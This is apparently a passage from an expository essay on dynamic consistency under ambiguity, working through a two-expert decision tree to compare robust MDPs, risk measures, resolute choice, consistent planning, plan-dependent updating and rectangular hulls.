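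A proof by Joel Goh and co-authors, which Grand-Clément adapts, uses a network of towns and one-way roads. A traveller receives 1 whenever she is in her home town. She has no choices to make, and her transition probabilities can take any values that use only existing roads, provided the probabilities of entering each town add up to one. The worst case keeps her away from home for as long as possible. With $n$ towns, she returns after at most $n$ periods on average, and her expected total is at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It can be this low only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a trip exists, and deciding that is NP-hard. The set isn't rectangular, because the condition on entering a town links the transition probabilities out of different towns.

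Li shows that finding the best plan is NP-hard even if the agent has just two candidate models. She can easily evaluate a given plan by computing its cost under each model and taking the higher. But suppose that each stage $t$ involves a whole number $w_t$ and two possible actions. Under the first model, one action costs $w_t$ and the other costs nothing, and under the second model the costs are swapped. A plan that doesn't randomise divides the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case cost is the larger of the two sums. Finding the best plan would therefore settle whether the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, which is also NP-hard. Li uses a different construction to prove the same for plans that randomise, and shows that an agent who improves such a plan by small changes can get stuck far from the best one.

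Li's theorems are about plans that depend only on the current state and stage. In the numerical example, an agent with a memory would do much better, because she could learn which model is right from whether she incurs the first cost, and then avoid all later costs. But memory isn't a general remedy because, as Li notes, the space needed to store a plan that depends on the whole history can grow exponentially with the number of stages.

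Some sets that link the stages are still manageable. Grand-Clément describes a model in which the true transition probabilities may deviate from the agent's best estimate at most $k$ times. She can add the number of past deviations to her description of the state, which makes the enlarged problem rectangular. More general versions of this method work only if she can observe the transition probabilities as well as the states, which is often impossible.

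Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, find another class of sets, which limit the distance from an estimate, and develop algorithms for evaluating plans with them by breaking each set into infinitely many rectangular ones. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) covers agents who care about their long-run average reward. Bellman-type equations usually fail in this case too, and the best plan may have to depend on the past.

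### What recursion rules out

Marinacci and colleagues found that, under a standard assumption, a recursive agent, who evaluates her plans one stage at a time, must be equally averse to ambiguity however well off she is. An exchange between two days shows why. Let $u_0$ be her utility today, $\beta$ her discount factor, and $\xi$ the uncertain value of everything from tomorrow on. She values her plan at $u_0 + \beta I(\xi)$, where $I$ is her rule for turning an uncertain value into a single number. Under Gamma-maximin, $I$ is the lower prevision.

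Most theorists also assume that if one plan leads to at least as good a stream of consumption as another in every state of the world, it is at least as good overall. Marinacci and colleagues call this state monotonicity. Now let the agent give up $\beta k$ units of utility today in return for $k$ units for certain tomorrow. Her discounted total is unchanged in every state, so she must be indifferent:

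$$u_0 + \beta I(\xi) = (u_0 - \beta k) + \beta I(\xi + k) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(\xi + k) = I(\xi) + k.$$

A sure gain therefore raises the value of an uncertain prospect by exactly its own amount. Economists call this constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Antoine Bommier and co-authors had already derived the equation for uncertainty about the next period. Marinacci and colleagues prove that it also holds for her ranking of whole plans at the outset.

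This is a drawback, because experiments by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido suggest that people become less averse to ambiguity as they get better off. To allow for this in a recursive model, Marinacci and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, which requires the agent to prefer a plan if it is at least as good as the alternative in every period as well as in every state. The agent then no longer ranks plans only by their total utility in each state.

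They regard this as a minor sacrifice, but one of their own examples makes it look odd. An agent with a discount factor of 0.1 and an uncertain income can receive 1 unit today or 10 tomorrow. Her discounted total is the same either way in every state, yet she values the plan with the delayed payment at 1.0648 and the other at 1.0645, so she would pay a little to delay the payment.

If a recursive agent satisfies state monotonicity and likes to hedge, her preferences must have what economists call a variational form:

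$$I(\xi) = \min_{p}\,\big\{E_p(\xi) + c(p)\big\},$$

where $c(p)$ is a penalty that makes implausible distributions count for less. Gamma-maximin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it. With other penalties, the agent can be dynamically consistent without a rectangular set. Apart from discounting, it is enough that the penalty for a joint distribution equals the penalty for its marginal plus the expected penalty for its conditionals. Relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, always has this property. An agent can therefore start from a single reference distribution and penalise all others by their relative entropy to it, without having to recombine anything.

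The argument about moving utility between days doesn't apply if the agent receives a single payment at the end. Marinacci and colleagues show that a recursive agent may then have any attitude to uncertainty. Their example is an agent who has one distribution over states and is more cautious about uncertain states than about lotteries with known chances. The example therefore doesn't help an agent who is unsure which distribution is right.

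A popular model for such a person is the smooth ambiguity model. The agent assigns a probability $\pi(\mu)$ to each candidate distribution $\mu$ and values an option $f$ at

$$V(f) = \phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_\mu \pi(\mu)\,\phi\big(E_\mu[u(f)]\big)\Big).$$

If $\phi$ is concave, she dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot between the candidates. Unlike Gamma-maximin, the model allows this dislike to fade as she becomes better off. Marinacci and colleagues report a result of Savochkin and co-authors (2022) for an agent who learns which of two events has occurred. $\phi$ must be linear or have the form $-e^{-\theta x}$ for her to both keep to her plans and ignore branches that can no longer occur. If it is linear, she maximises expected utility. If it is exponential, her ambiguity aversion stays constant as she becomes better off, so the model loses much of its appeal.

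### Risk measures

The same mathematics appears in finance, where a risk measure gives an uncertain return $X$ a single score. A measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

- A return that is never lower gets a score that is at least as high.
- Adding a sure amount raises the score by that amount.
- A mixture of two returns scores at least as high as the mixture of their scores.
- Doubling a return doubles its score, and likewise for any other positive multiple.

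Grand-Clément explains that, with finitely many states, every coherent measure is the lowest expected value over some closed, convex set of distributions. Every such measure is therefore a lower prevision. Whether an investor who uses one keeps to her plans depends on whether its set is rectangular.

Conditional value at risk is a coherent measure that fails this test. At level $\lambda$, it is the average return over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of cases. The corresponding set contains every distribution that gives each state at most $1/\lambda$ times its actual probability.

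Suppose an investor uses the measure with $\lambda = 1/2$ and is about to see two tosses of a fair coin. If the first lands tails, she receives 6. If it lands heads, she can take a sure 1, or a gamble that pays 6 if the second toss lands heads and nothing otherwise. At the start, the plan to take the gamble scores 3, because the worst half of the cases contains one that pays 0 and one that pays 6. The plan to take the sure 1 scores 1. But after heads, the worst half of the gamble is the case that pays nothing, so she takes the sure 1. Her set isn't rectangular. It allows a probability of 1 for heads on the first toss and for losing the gamble after heads, but it limits the probability of both together to 1/2.

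The entropic risk measure, $-\frac{1}{\theta}\log E(e^{-\theta X})$ with $\theta > 0$, doesn't have this problem. It depends on $X$ only through an ordinary expectation, so the law of total expectation applies and the investor can evaluate it stage by stage. But it isn't coherent, since doubling a return doesn't in general double its score.

An investor who wants a coherent measure can also apply conditional value at risk separately at each stage. She will keep to her plans, but she becomes more cautious with every stage she adds. With ten tosses of a fair coin and $\lambda = 1/2$, the original measure averages over the worst 512 of the 1,024 possible sequences, while the stage-by-stage version uses only the worst one.

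## What an agent can do when plan and later choice conflict

An investor who applies conditional value at risk separately at each stage avoids the conflict between plan and later choice, but this changes how she evaluates everything from the start. Other responses let an agent keep her credal set, her decision rule or both. The example with two experts is small enough to test them all. The agent learns whether $a$ or $b$ has happened, then chooses between a sure 3 and a bet that pays 10 if $Y=1$.

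Expert 1 gives $a$ a probability of 0.4 and values the bet at 2 after $a$ and 7 after $b$. Expert 2 gives $a$ a probability of 0.6 and values the bet at 5 in either case. The agent's credal set contains both distributions and their mixtures. Under Gamma-maximin, she plans to bet whatever happens, a plan whose lower prevision is 5.0. But if $a$ happens, she takes the sure 3 instead, and so ends up following a plan whose lower prevision at the start was only 3.8.

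### Keeping to the plan

McClennen's resolute chooser bets after $a$ because she planned to, so she keeps the full 5.0. She doesn't have to change her beliefs or predict her own behaviour.

It is harder to explain why she would stick to the plan. The bet after $b$ made up for a possibly bad bet after $a$, but it can no longer pay. If she still prefers to bet, she is taking into account a risk she has already run, as Machina's agent does. If she prefers the sure 3 and bets anyway, she acts against her own preference, and it isn't obvious why an earlier resolution should override it. She could sign a contract that fines her for taking the 3, but then she would face a different decision tree.

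McClennen's defence compares whole ways of deciding instead of single choices. At the start of the tree, an agent who will abandon her plans can count on 3.8, and one who will keep them can count on 5.0. But the comparison does not entirely favour keeping plans in this tree, because Expert 1 values the abandoned plan at 5.0 and the choices actually made at 5.4.

The defence is much stronger if the sure amounts are 2.1 after $a$ and 5.1 after $b$. An agent who chooses afresh then takes the sure amount each time, because that improves her worst case by 0.1. Expert 1 values taking the sure amounts at 3.9 and Expert 2 at 3.3, while both value the original plan at 5.0, so she gives up at least 1.1 whichever expert is right.

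Even then, the argument is about her policy as a whole. Once $a$ has happened, 2.1 is still slightly better than the bet if Expert 1 is right, and she will never again be in the position from which the plan looked best. If she thinks only what lies ahead can give her a reason to act, the earlier comparison will not persuade her to follow the plan. But she can be resolute without regret if she thinks a good policy can give her a reason to act on it.

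### Planning around the later choice

An agent who doubts that she will keep a plan can allow for this when she makes it. Strotz advised his consumer with changing tastes to choose the best of the plans he would actually follow. Economists call this consistent planning, and *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2011) develops it for agents who are uncertain about the probabilities.

The agent starts with her last decisions and predicts each from the preferences she will have at that point. She then discards every plan that includes a choice she won't make, and picks the best of the others. If she will be indifferent at a later node, she assumes she will choose whatever looks best from the earlier node. In the two-expert tree, she predicts she will take the sure 3 after $a$ and bet after $b$. That is the only plan left, so she settles for 3.8.

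In other trees, her prediction also changes what she does first. Siniscalchi adds a safe option to the two-stage version of Ellsberg's urn. Before the draw, the agent can exchange her later bet for a payment of 1 if the ball is yellow and 1/2 otherwise. The safe option has a lower prevision of 1/2, compared with 2/3 for the plan to bet on black and 1/3 for the plan to bet on red. She knows she would end up betting on red, so she takes the safe option.

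Consistent planning assumes that the agent predicts her own choices correctly, but nobody can observe these predictions directly. Economists have usually handled this by modelling consistent planning as a game between several "selves" of one person, each in control at a different time. Critics find this a strange account of an individual. Siniscalchi avoids the selves by starting from a single ranking of whole decision trees, which the agent holds at the outset. In our example, a consistent planner is indifferent between the full tree and the tree without the bet after $a$, because she would never have used the bet. She strictly prefers the tree without the sure 3 after $a$ to the full tree, and will pay up to 1.2 to have that option removed.

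An observer can therefore tell from her present choices which option she expects to take after $a$. Siniscalchi proves that suitable conditions on her ranking of trees characterise consistent planning, for any decision model and any updating rule. He needs a separate condition for ties, because if the condition that she predicts herself correctly also covered ties, then under assumptions that nearly all standard models meet, she would have to satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle that excludes the usual Ellsberg choices.

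A consistent planner gives up a plan worth 5.0 for one worth 3.8, although she knows that nothing outside her prevents her from betting after $a$. With sure amounts of 2.1 and 5.1, she even settles for an outcome that both experts consider worse. She can defend this by saying that a plan she won't carry out isn't available to her, so it would be foolish to rely on it. This defence seems right as advice to someone who knows how she will choose. But it assumes her later preference, so it doesn't show that a rational agent would have that preference.

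Consistent planning also needs a definite prediction of the agent's later choice, which maximality and E-admissibility often don't give. After $a$, both rules permit either option. Seidenfeld also solves the tree backwards, but lets the agent treat such an undecided choice as a chance event of unknown probability. If $q$ is the probability that she will bet after $a$, the tree is worth $5.4 - 0.4q$ according to Expert 1 and $3.8 + 1.2q$ according to Expert 2.

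Suppose she can take a sure 4 at the start instead of entering the tree. In normal form, E-admissibility rules out the 4, because the plan to bet either way is worth 5.0 under every distribution in her set. Under Seidenfeld's method, she may take the 4, because the tree is worth only 3.8 if Expert 2 is right and $q$ is 0.

Here the agent treats her own future decision as an uncertain event outside her control, and may give up a whole unit to avoid depending on it. The method also doesn't prevent her from refusing both of Elga's bets. If her probability for $H$ is 0.8 and she expects to accept bet B later, refusing bet A is worth 10 to her and accepting it is worth at most 5, so she may refuse A. When bet B is offered, she may refuse that too. Defenders of the method can reply that it isn't supposed to reproduce the normal-form solution, because an agent who can't bind herself can choose only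 her first move at the start, and doesn't yet know what she will do after it.

### Updating with the plan in mind

An agent can update her beliefs in a way that makes her want to keep her plan, instead of predicting that she will abandon it. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) propose update rules that do this for Gamma-maximin. The agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in her credal set. Which ones she keeps depends on her preferences, the event she has learned and the choice problem.

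Consider a mixture that puts weight $\lambda$ on Expert 1 and $1-\lambda$ on Expert 2. Its probability of $Y=1$ after $a$ is

$$P_\lambda(Y=1 \mid a) = \frac{0.3 - 0.22\lambda}{0.6 - 0.2\lambda}.$$

The bet is worth at least as much as the sure 3 if this probability is at least 0.3, which holds when $\lambda$ is at most 0.75. If the agent drops all mixtures that put more than 0.75 weight on Expert 1, the lower prevision of the bet after $a$ rises from 2 to 3, and her plan is acceptable again. After $b$ she can keep the whole set, since the bet is already the better option under every member.

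With a limit of exactly 0.75, the two options tie, so she may still take the sure 3 and end up with 3.8. She strictly prefers the bet only if the limit is below 0.75. At 0.7, for example, the bet's lower prevision is about 3.17.

Hanany and Klibanoff present their rules as the first to reconcile the usual Ellsberg choices with dynamic consistency after every event that the agent doesn't treat as negligible. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff 2009) extends the approach to other ambiguity-averse preferences and to models based on regret. The set has to be recalculated for each plan, and *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom 2011) provides algorithms for Gamma-maximin that the authors describe as easy to implement.

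The main objection is that the agent's updated beliefs depend on things that are not evidence. In our tree, we can change the sure amount after $a$ and leave everything else alone. She still plans to bet in both cases, but she has to drop different distributions:

| Sure amount after $a$ | Highest weight she may keep on Expert 1 | Probability of $Y=1$ after $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
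| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.4 to 0.5 |

A better alternative to the bet makes her more confident that the bet will win. Her confidence also depends on what she would have received after $b$. If $b$ had led to a fixed 3, she would have planned to take the sure 3 after $a$, and she could then have kept every distribution.

One can reply that the smaller set doesn't have to represent her beliefs. She might keep the full set as a record of her evidence and use the smaller one only to choose, much as Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set that represents her preferences. The rule then no longer makes her believe things for bad reasons. But she still drops a distribution because it would make her abandon the plan, so the rule gives her no independent reason to keep the plan.

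Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel devised another update of this type for learning agents, as part of their theory of infra-Bayesianism. The agent keeps every distribution, along with the probability it gave to the event she has observed and the value it gave to the branches that did not occur. After $a$, she therefore still counts the expected contribution of the bet after $b$, which is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 for Expert 1 and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for Expert 2. The bet after $a$ adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Expert 1 and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for Expert 2, so both totals are 5.0. The sure 3 adds 1.2 and 1.8, for totals of 5.4 and 3.8. The worst case is 5.0 for the bet and 3.8 for the sure amount, as at the start, so she bets. She can follow the plan without adjusting her beliefs about $Y$ to fit it, but to update she has to remember what she would have received on branches that she now knows did not occur.

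### Enlarging the set

The agent could also change her beliefs before she starts, replacing her credal set with its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In our example, the hull is the recombined set, under which the plan to bet in both cases is worth only 3.2. She therefore plans to take the sure 3 after $a$ and bet after $b$, and she later follows that plan.

The agent with the hull makes the same choices as the consistent planner and also values them at 3.8. But the consistent planner would pay up to 1.2 to remove the option of a sure 3 after $a$, while the agent with the hull would pay nothing because she doesn't think the plan to bet either way is any better.

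Her evidence suggests that it is. Suppose someone offers her, before the first stage, a ticket that costs 4 and pays 10 if $Y=1$. Both experts value the payment at 5.0. With the hull she turns the ticket down, because the hull includes a distribution that neither expert holds, under which the payment is worth only 3.2.

Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, distinguish the set of distributions that represents an agent's information from the set she selects to evaluate her options. They show that dynamic consistency requires the selected set to be rectangular, even if the information is not. The agent may therefore have to use distributions that her information excludes, which they call "overselection". They consider it reasonable to accept overselection for the sake of consistency.

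Two further conditions limit which distributions she can add to her information. If her information consists of a single distribution that fits what she has observed, she must use that distribution. If one option is better than another under every distribution in her information, and she will learn both payoffs from the next piece of news, she must prefer the better option. Riedel and colleagues prove that the selected set then lies inside the rectangular hull. If the information is already rectangular, she adds no distributions to it.

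The conditions also ensure that the added distributions affect only how the agent judges plans before the news arrives. After $a$, an agent with the hull gives $Y=1$ a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, as she would with the original set. The hull is the largest set the conditions allow, and she could use a smaller one. An agent who selected Expert 2's distribution alone would also satisfy the conditions, and would bet after either result.

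Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, arrive at the whole hull. In their example, a group of epidemiologists advises a prime minister early in a pandemic. If all the experts prefer one policy, the group recommends it. If they disagree, the group follows a precautionary principle and judges each policy by the lowest expected utility any expert assigns it, which is Gamma-maximin. The group may then recommend a policy that it will want to reverse whatever it later learns.

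To prevent this, Bastianello and colleagues revise the unanimous judgements before the group applies the precautionary principle. The revision may drop judgements but may not add or reverse any, since the group has received no new information. It must keep comparisons between a sure outcome and a bet on a single first-stage result, and every judgement the experts would agree on after the news.

In our example, the first requirement keeps the probability of $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second keeps the conditional probabilities of $Y$ within the experts' ranges. The first alone would not restrict the probabilities of $Y$ at all, and the second alone would not restrict the probability of $a$. Bastianello and colleagues prove that keeping both kinds of judgement while dropping as many others as possible corresponds exactly to the rectangular hull.

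Bastianello and colleagues describe the result as adding new experts, each with a veto. The hull in our example has eight corners, two of which are the original experts, so the panel gains six members. Both original experts agreed that the ticket was worth buying at 4, but some of the new members object. A prime minister could fairly ask why an opinion that none of the advisers holds should block a recommendation they all support. Bastianello and colleagues would answer that dynamic consistency is itself part of rationality, so a group that wants to follow the precautionary principle must consider today what it will learn tomorrow. This justifies the new members if the group is sure that it will apply the principle again after the news. If it could commit to a policy now, it wouldn't need them.

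### What the agent expects to learn

All these responses presuppose a conflict. Hill (2013) argues in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* that often there is none, because the conflict appears in a decision tree drawn by the theorist, while consistency between plans and later choices only concerns the situations that the agent herself plans for. For example, someone who invests in a drug company during a trial may expect to hear whether the drug performed badly, but also think that the company could publish the full results or nothing at all. The branches of a theorist's tree with only "bad" and "not bad" may not be the ones she has in mind.

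In the two-expert example, suppose the agent chooses between a ticket on $Y$ that is valid whether $a$ or $b$ happens and a contract that pays 3 if $a$ happens and gives her the ticket if $b$ happens. If she learns $a$, she prefers the contract, and if she learns $b$, the two are the same. If she thinks she may also learn nothing, the preferences she expects to have later disagree, because with no new information she would use the experts' set and prefer the ticket, by 5.0 to 3.8. Hill's version of dynamic consistency then lets her rank either option first today, since it constrains her only when one option is at least as good in every situation she envisages.

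Hill also shows how to construct a suitable initial set of probabilities. The agent combines her possible later beliefs freely, weighted by the probabilities of the situations in which she would hold them. Suppose she gives "learning nothing" a probability of 1/2, and otherwise expects to learn $a$ with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The ticket then initially has a lower prevision of 0.5 × 5.0 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 4.1, against 3.8 for the contract. She can prefer the ticket now and the contract after $a$ and still be consistent in Hill's sense, without having to consider branches that can no longer occur.

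Oddly, this construction raises the value of the ticket from 4.1 to 5.0 if she learns nothing, although she has received no news about $a$, $b$ or $Y$. The same happens in Hill's own example. The investor has solid evidence that the drug will perform at a regular level with probability 1/3, but the set that makes her consistent lets this probability range from 5/18 to 17/36. So she too has to use distributions that her evidence excludes, although fewer than the full hull would require.

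Hill proves that if the agent knows she will learn $a$ or $b$ and nothing else, she can satisfy his condition only with a rectangular set. He takes this as a new argument for such sets. When an analyst and an agent agree on the tree, the agent's beliefs should be rectangular relative to it, and if they aren't, the analyst should check whether the agent has the same tree in mind.

That is good advice for an economist who has guessed at someone else's expectations. It helps our agent less, because she got her credal set by asking two experts and she understands the tree. Knowing exactly what she will learn gives her no evidence for a distribution that combines one expert's marginal with the other's conditionals. By Hill's theorem, her set can't be consistent in this tree, so she still has to choose between enlarging the set and living with the conflict.

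### Do the conflicts discredit ambiguity aversion?

Some economists see the need for so many repairs as a reason to give up on the preferences that cause the trouble. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that the usual Ellsberg choices are mistakes, as can be seen from their consequences in decision trees. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, by which a choice is rational if the agent doesn't regret it after someone takes her through an analysis of the problem that adds no new information. People who judge a combination of two events more probable than one of the events alone typically fail this test, because they are embarrassed once they see the error. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that the Ellsberg choices should be just as embarrassing to anyone who follows them through a tree.

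Their best-known example concerns sunk costs, and it also applies to the two experts. Suppose the agent will receive a fixed 3 after $b$ unless she pays a small fee in advance for the option to bet there too. If she pays, her best plan is to bet after both $a$ and $b$. If she doesn't, her best plan is to take the sure 3 after $a$. When $a$ happens, a resolute agent bets if she paid the fee and takes the 3 if she didn't, although the option she paid for applies only after $b$. Her choice therefore depends on a sunk cost, which economists teach their students to ignore.

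An agent can escape this charge by giving up resoluteness, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to the alternatives too. A naive agent, who doesn't foresee her change of mind, may make choices that are worse whatever happens. A consistent planner may refuse free information. Plan-dependent updating violates what they call fact-based updating, the principle that beliefs should change only in response to facts. They regard the separation of beliefs from tastes as Savage's great achievement, and think it is pointless if tastes can alter beliefs. The published version, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), keeps these criticisms.

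They also offer an explanation of the Ellsberg choices that is consistent with expected utility. Outside the laboratory, the person who offers a bet can often influence the odds, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. People carry this habit over to an urn that nobody can manipulate. This may well describe many laboratory subjects, but it fits our agent less well, since nobody is manipulating $Y$ and she is cautious because her two advisers disagree.

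Siniscalchi replied to them in a 2009 comment, arguing that the behaviour they find absurd reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. His theory of consistent planning supports this reply in the case of information. As he points out, a consistent planner turns down free information only when doing so also limits her later options. In the two-expert tree, the agent will pay up to 1.2 to choose before the first stage. She is paying for the commitment, since she would happily learn whether $a$ or $b$ has happened if someone held her to the bet.

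Hill instead answers this charge by arguing that an agent's beliefs may reasonably depend on whether she decides to receive information, because that decision changes what she expects to believe later. Similarly, the risk of damage to a house can depend on which insurance the owner buys. He proves that information never has negative value if the set she would hold after accepting it lies within the set she would hold after refusing it. On his account, an agent refuses free information only if she thinks accepting it will make her lose other information she had been expecting.

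Siniscalchi's reply shows that the consistent planner behaves coherently and predictably. But she still pays to restrict her own later choices, which is odd because neither her tastes nor her evidence has changed in a way she didn't foresee. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can say that this is exactly what counts against her. They explicitly leave aside theories in which the agent's preferences are incomplete, however, so their criticism doesn't extend to an agent who uses maximality or E-admissibility, whatever she decides to do about Elga's bets.

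Their own test also gives different results in different trees. Suppose the agent takes the sure 3 after $a$, and someone then points out that she has departed from a plan worth 5.0. She can answer that Expert 1 may be right, and that by his figures her actual choices were worth 5.4. If the sure amounts are 2.1 and 5.1, she cannot give this answer, because both experts would have told her at the start that her choices would lose more than a fifth of the plan's value.
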